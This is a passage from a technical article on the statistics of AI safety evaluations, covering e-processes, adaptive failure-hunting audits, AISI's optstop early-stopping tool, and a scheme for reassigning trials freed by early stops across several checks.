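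One fix is to use the highest value each e-process has reached. This is safe when the e-processes are independent, but Tavyrikov and colleagues construct a dependent example in which the false discovery rate rises to about 1.08 times its limit. In their more ordinary simulation of 200 hypotheses, the rate stayed below the limit. They restore the guarantee by shrinking the peak values, for instance by replacing a peak E with √E − 1. Flagging only one of four checks would then require a peak of 6,561 instead of 80.

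For four checks, the fixed level of 80 seems the better choice. Ville's inequality applies to the highest value each check's e-process reaches, so a flag stays valid even if the evaluator runs another batch. E-BH becomes more attractive when there are dozens of checks and the model might fail several of them. If one check's results affect how long another runs, each e-process must also stay fair given the combined history of all the checks.

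### Audits that hunt for failures

Some testers deliberately look for a model's weak spots, which violates the condition that prompts come at random from one population. Zhou and colleagues handle this with the two null hypotheses described earlier. If the first, the *model's null*, is true, an input drawn at random from any sizeable group (at least 5% of use in their experiments) will meet the performance target on average, so the bets stay fair however the auditor chooses the group.

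Rejecting this null doesn't show exactly which group is weak. Under the second, the *auditor's null*, the search has m trials to settle on a weak group, and evidence against the null can only start to build after those trials. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better, because an auditor who is about to find a weakness can't be distinguished from one who never will. At most one of the two nulls can be true, so both tests can use a flag level of 20 without correction.

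A passed audit is evidence about the whole system only if the search was strong enough. Even then, the proof holds only as the budget grows.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues took 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated a system that performed below its 85% target on chemistry. An auditor who already knew the weak spot could reject the null hypothesis that the system met its target after 15 to 25 questions. An adaptive auditor, which used each answer to decide where to look next, needed more questions but did much better than auditors who had fixed their sampling plan in advance, who often passed the faulty system. That verdict was technically correct, since their searches had found nothing, but a reader could easily take it as certifying that the system was safe.

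The other experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotators' labels 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given the categories. Both experiments used automated auditors, so they don't show how well the method works with human red-teamers. When an auditor writes new test cases instead of drawing them from real use, the conclusion applies only to the cases that auditor tends to write.

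### Stopping when an estimate is precise enough

The UK's AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends tests early for a different reason. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes how it tracks a *credible interval*, the Bayesian range that contains the true score with a stated probability, and stops under either of two rules:

- **Precision:** the 97% interval is narrower than a chosen width, 0.05 by default.
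- **Stabilisation:** the interval has almost stopped narrowing, so more trials would add little.

The tool applies these rules both to repeated runs of a single test item and to whole groups of items. Pilditch tested it in nine settings, which combined three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items, each run ten times. The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of these roughly 2,000 trials, and the shortened runs gave scores within 0.022 of the full ones.

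Much of that saving comes from the original plan's ten runs per item, which is a lot when most of the variance lies between items. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that leaner designs would save less. Pilditch also drew ordinary random samples of the same size as the shortened runs. For pass-or-fail and continuous scores, the averages of these random samples were within 0.017 of the full result. The tool is therefore useful mainly because it determines during the run how many trials are enough, which an evaluator without a reliable variance estimate can't know beforehand.

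However, precision is the wrong target when a test has a pass mark. The next table compares the number of trials needed to narrow a 97% interval to 0.05, under the normal approximation, with the average number the e-process needs to flag a model against the 1% threshold.

| True failure rate | Trials for a precise estimate | Trials for a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 | Usually no flag |
| 3% | 219 | 211 |
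| 10% | 678 | 38 |
| 30% | 1,582 | 10 |

A rule that ends testing once the estimate is precise enough stops soonest when the failure rate is 1%, but 75 trials can't distinguish an acceptable model from one that fails three times as often. It runs longest when the failure rate is 30%, although an evaluator can reject such a model without a precise estimate. The rule suits an evaluator who wants to report how large a problem is.

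Optstop has a safeguard for rare events. When the estimated score falls below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before applying the precision rule and tightens the stabilisation rule. None of the nine main settings had scores low enough to trigger this, so Pilditch tested it on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the run stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the run continued to 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%.

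That test set the trigger at 10% instead of the default 1%. An estimate of 2.7% is above the default trigger, so with standard settings the safeguard would probably have stayed off and the run would have stopped just as early. The safeguard also protects only against low scores, so when harm is rare, it helps only if harmful responses, rather than safe ones, are scored as 1. Anyone using the tool on a safety check should score harm as 1 and raise the trigger well above the pass mark.

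The tool doesn't control false alarms either. Pilditch argues that Bayesian conclusions remain valid whatever rule ended the test. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that a related claim, that stopping rules don't affect Bayesian measures of evidence, holds only under specific conditions. In Pilditch's own simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value about 80% of the time.

### Reassigning the trials that early stops free

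AISI hopes evaluators will redirect the computing they save to more uncertain areas, but the optstop experiments measured only the savings. A new design, which nobody has tried on real checks, combines early stopping with an ordinary final test. In the four-check example, it could work as follows.

1. Start with the power-optimal split of 512, 800, 288 and 200 trials.
2. On each check, keep one e-process against the claim that the model is acceptable, and another against the claim that it exceeds the threshold by at least the design gap.
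3. If the evidence against "acceptable" reaches 100, flag the check and stop it. If the evidence against "exceeds by the gap" reaches 100, clear the check and stop it.
4. Divide the unused trials among the checks still running, in proportion to their difficulty indices.
5. Give every check that reaches its last trial an ordinary one-sided test at 4% instead of 5%.

The early flag adds at most 1 percentage point to the false-alarm rate and the final test at most 4, so the total stays within 5%. Early clearance adds at most 1 percentage point to the miss probability. The final test is valid because each check's number of trials depends on the other checks' scores, not its own. This requires the checks to use separate prompts and graders. The argument is weaker if the evaluator also uses a check's own scores to revise the budget split, especially when those scores are skewed.

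The table gives approximate results if the bets use the right variances. The early flags are for a model that exceeds the threshold by three times the design gap, and the clearances are for a model that is below the threshold by the full design gap.

| What happens early | Trials freed | Power on the checks still running |
|---|---|---|
| No check stops | 0 | 86% |
| A flag on agent actions after about 50 trials | 150 | 89% |
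| A flag on harmful compliance after about 120 | 390 | 93% |
| A flag on data leakage after about 190 | 610 | 97% |
| Clearance of all checks except leakage after about 400 in total | 600 | 98% |

When nothing stops early, the stricter final test lowers power by two percentage points from the fixed-size design's 88%. A single early stop on any of the four checks more than makes up for that loss. The case in the last row may be the most common in practice, since a model that has reached its final evaluation will probably pass most checks comfortably, and the trials saved on those can go to the one in doubt. But if a model is close to every threshold, early stopping frees almost no trials, so the initial split still has to give each check enough power by itself.
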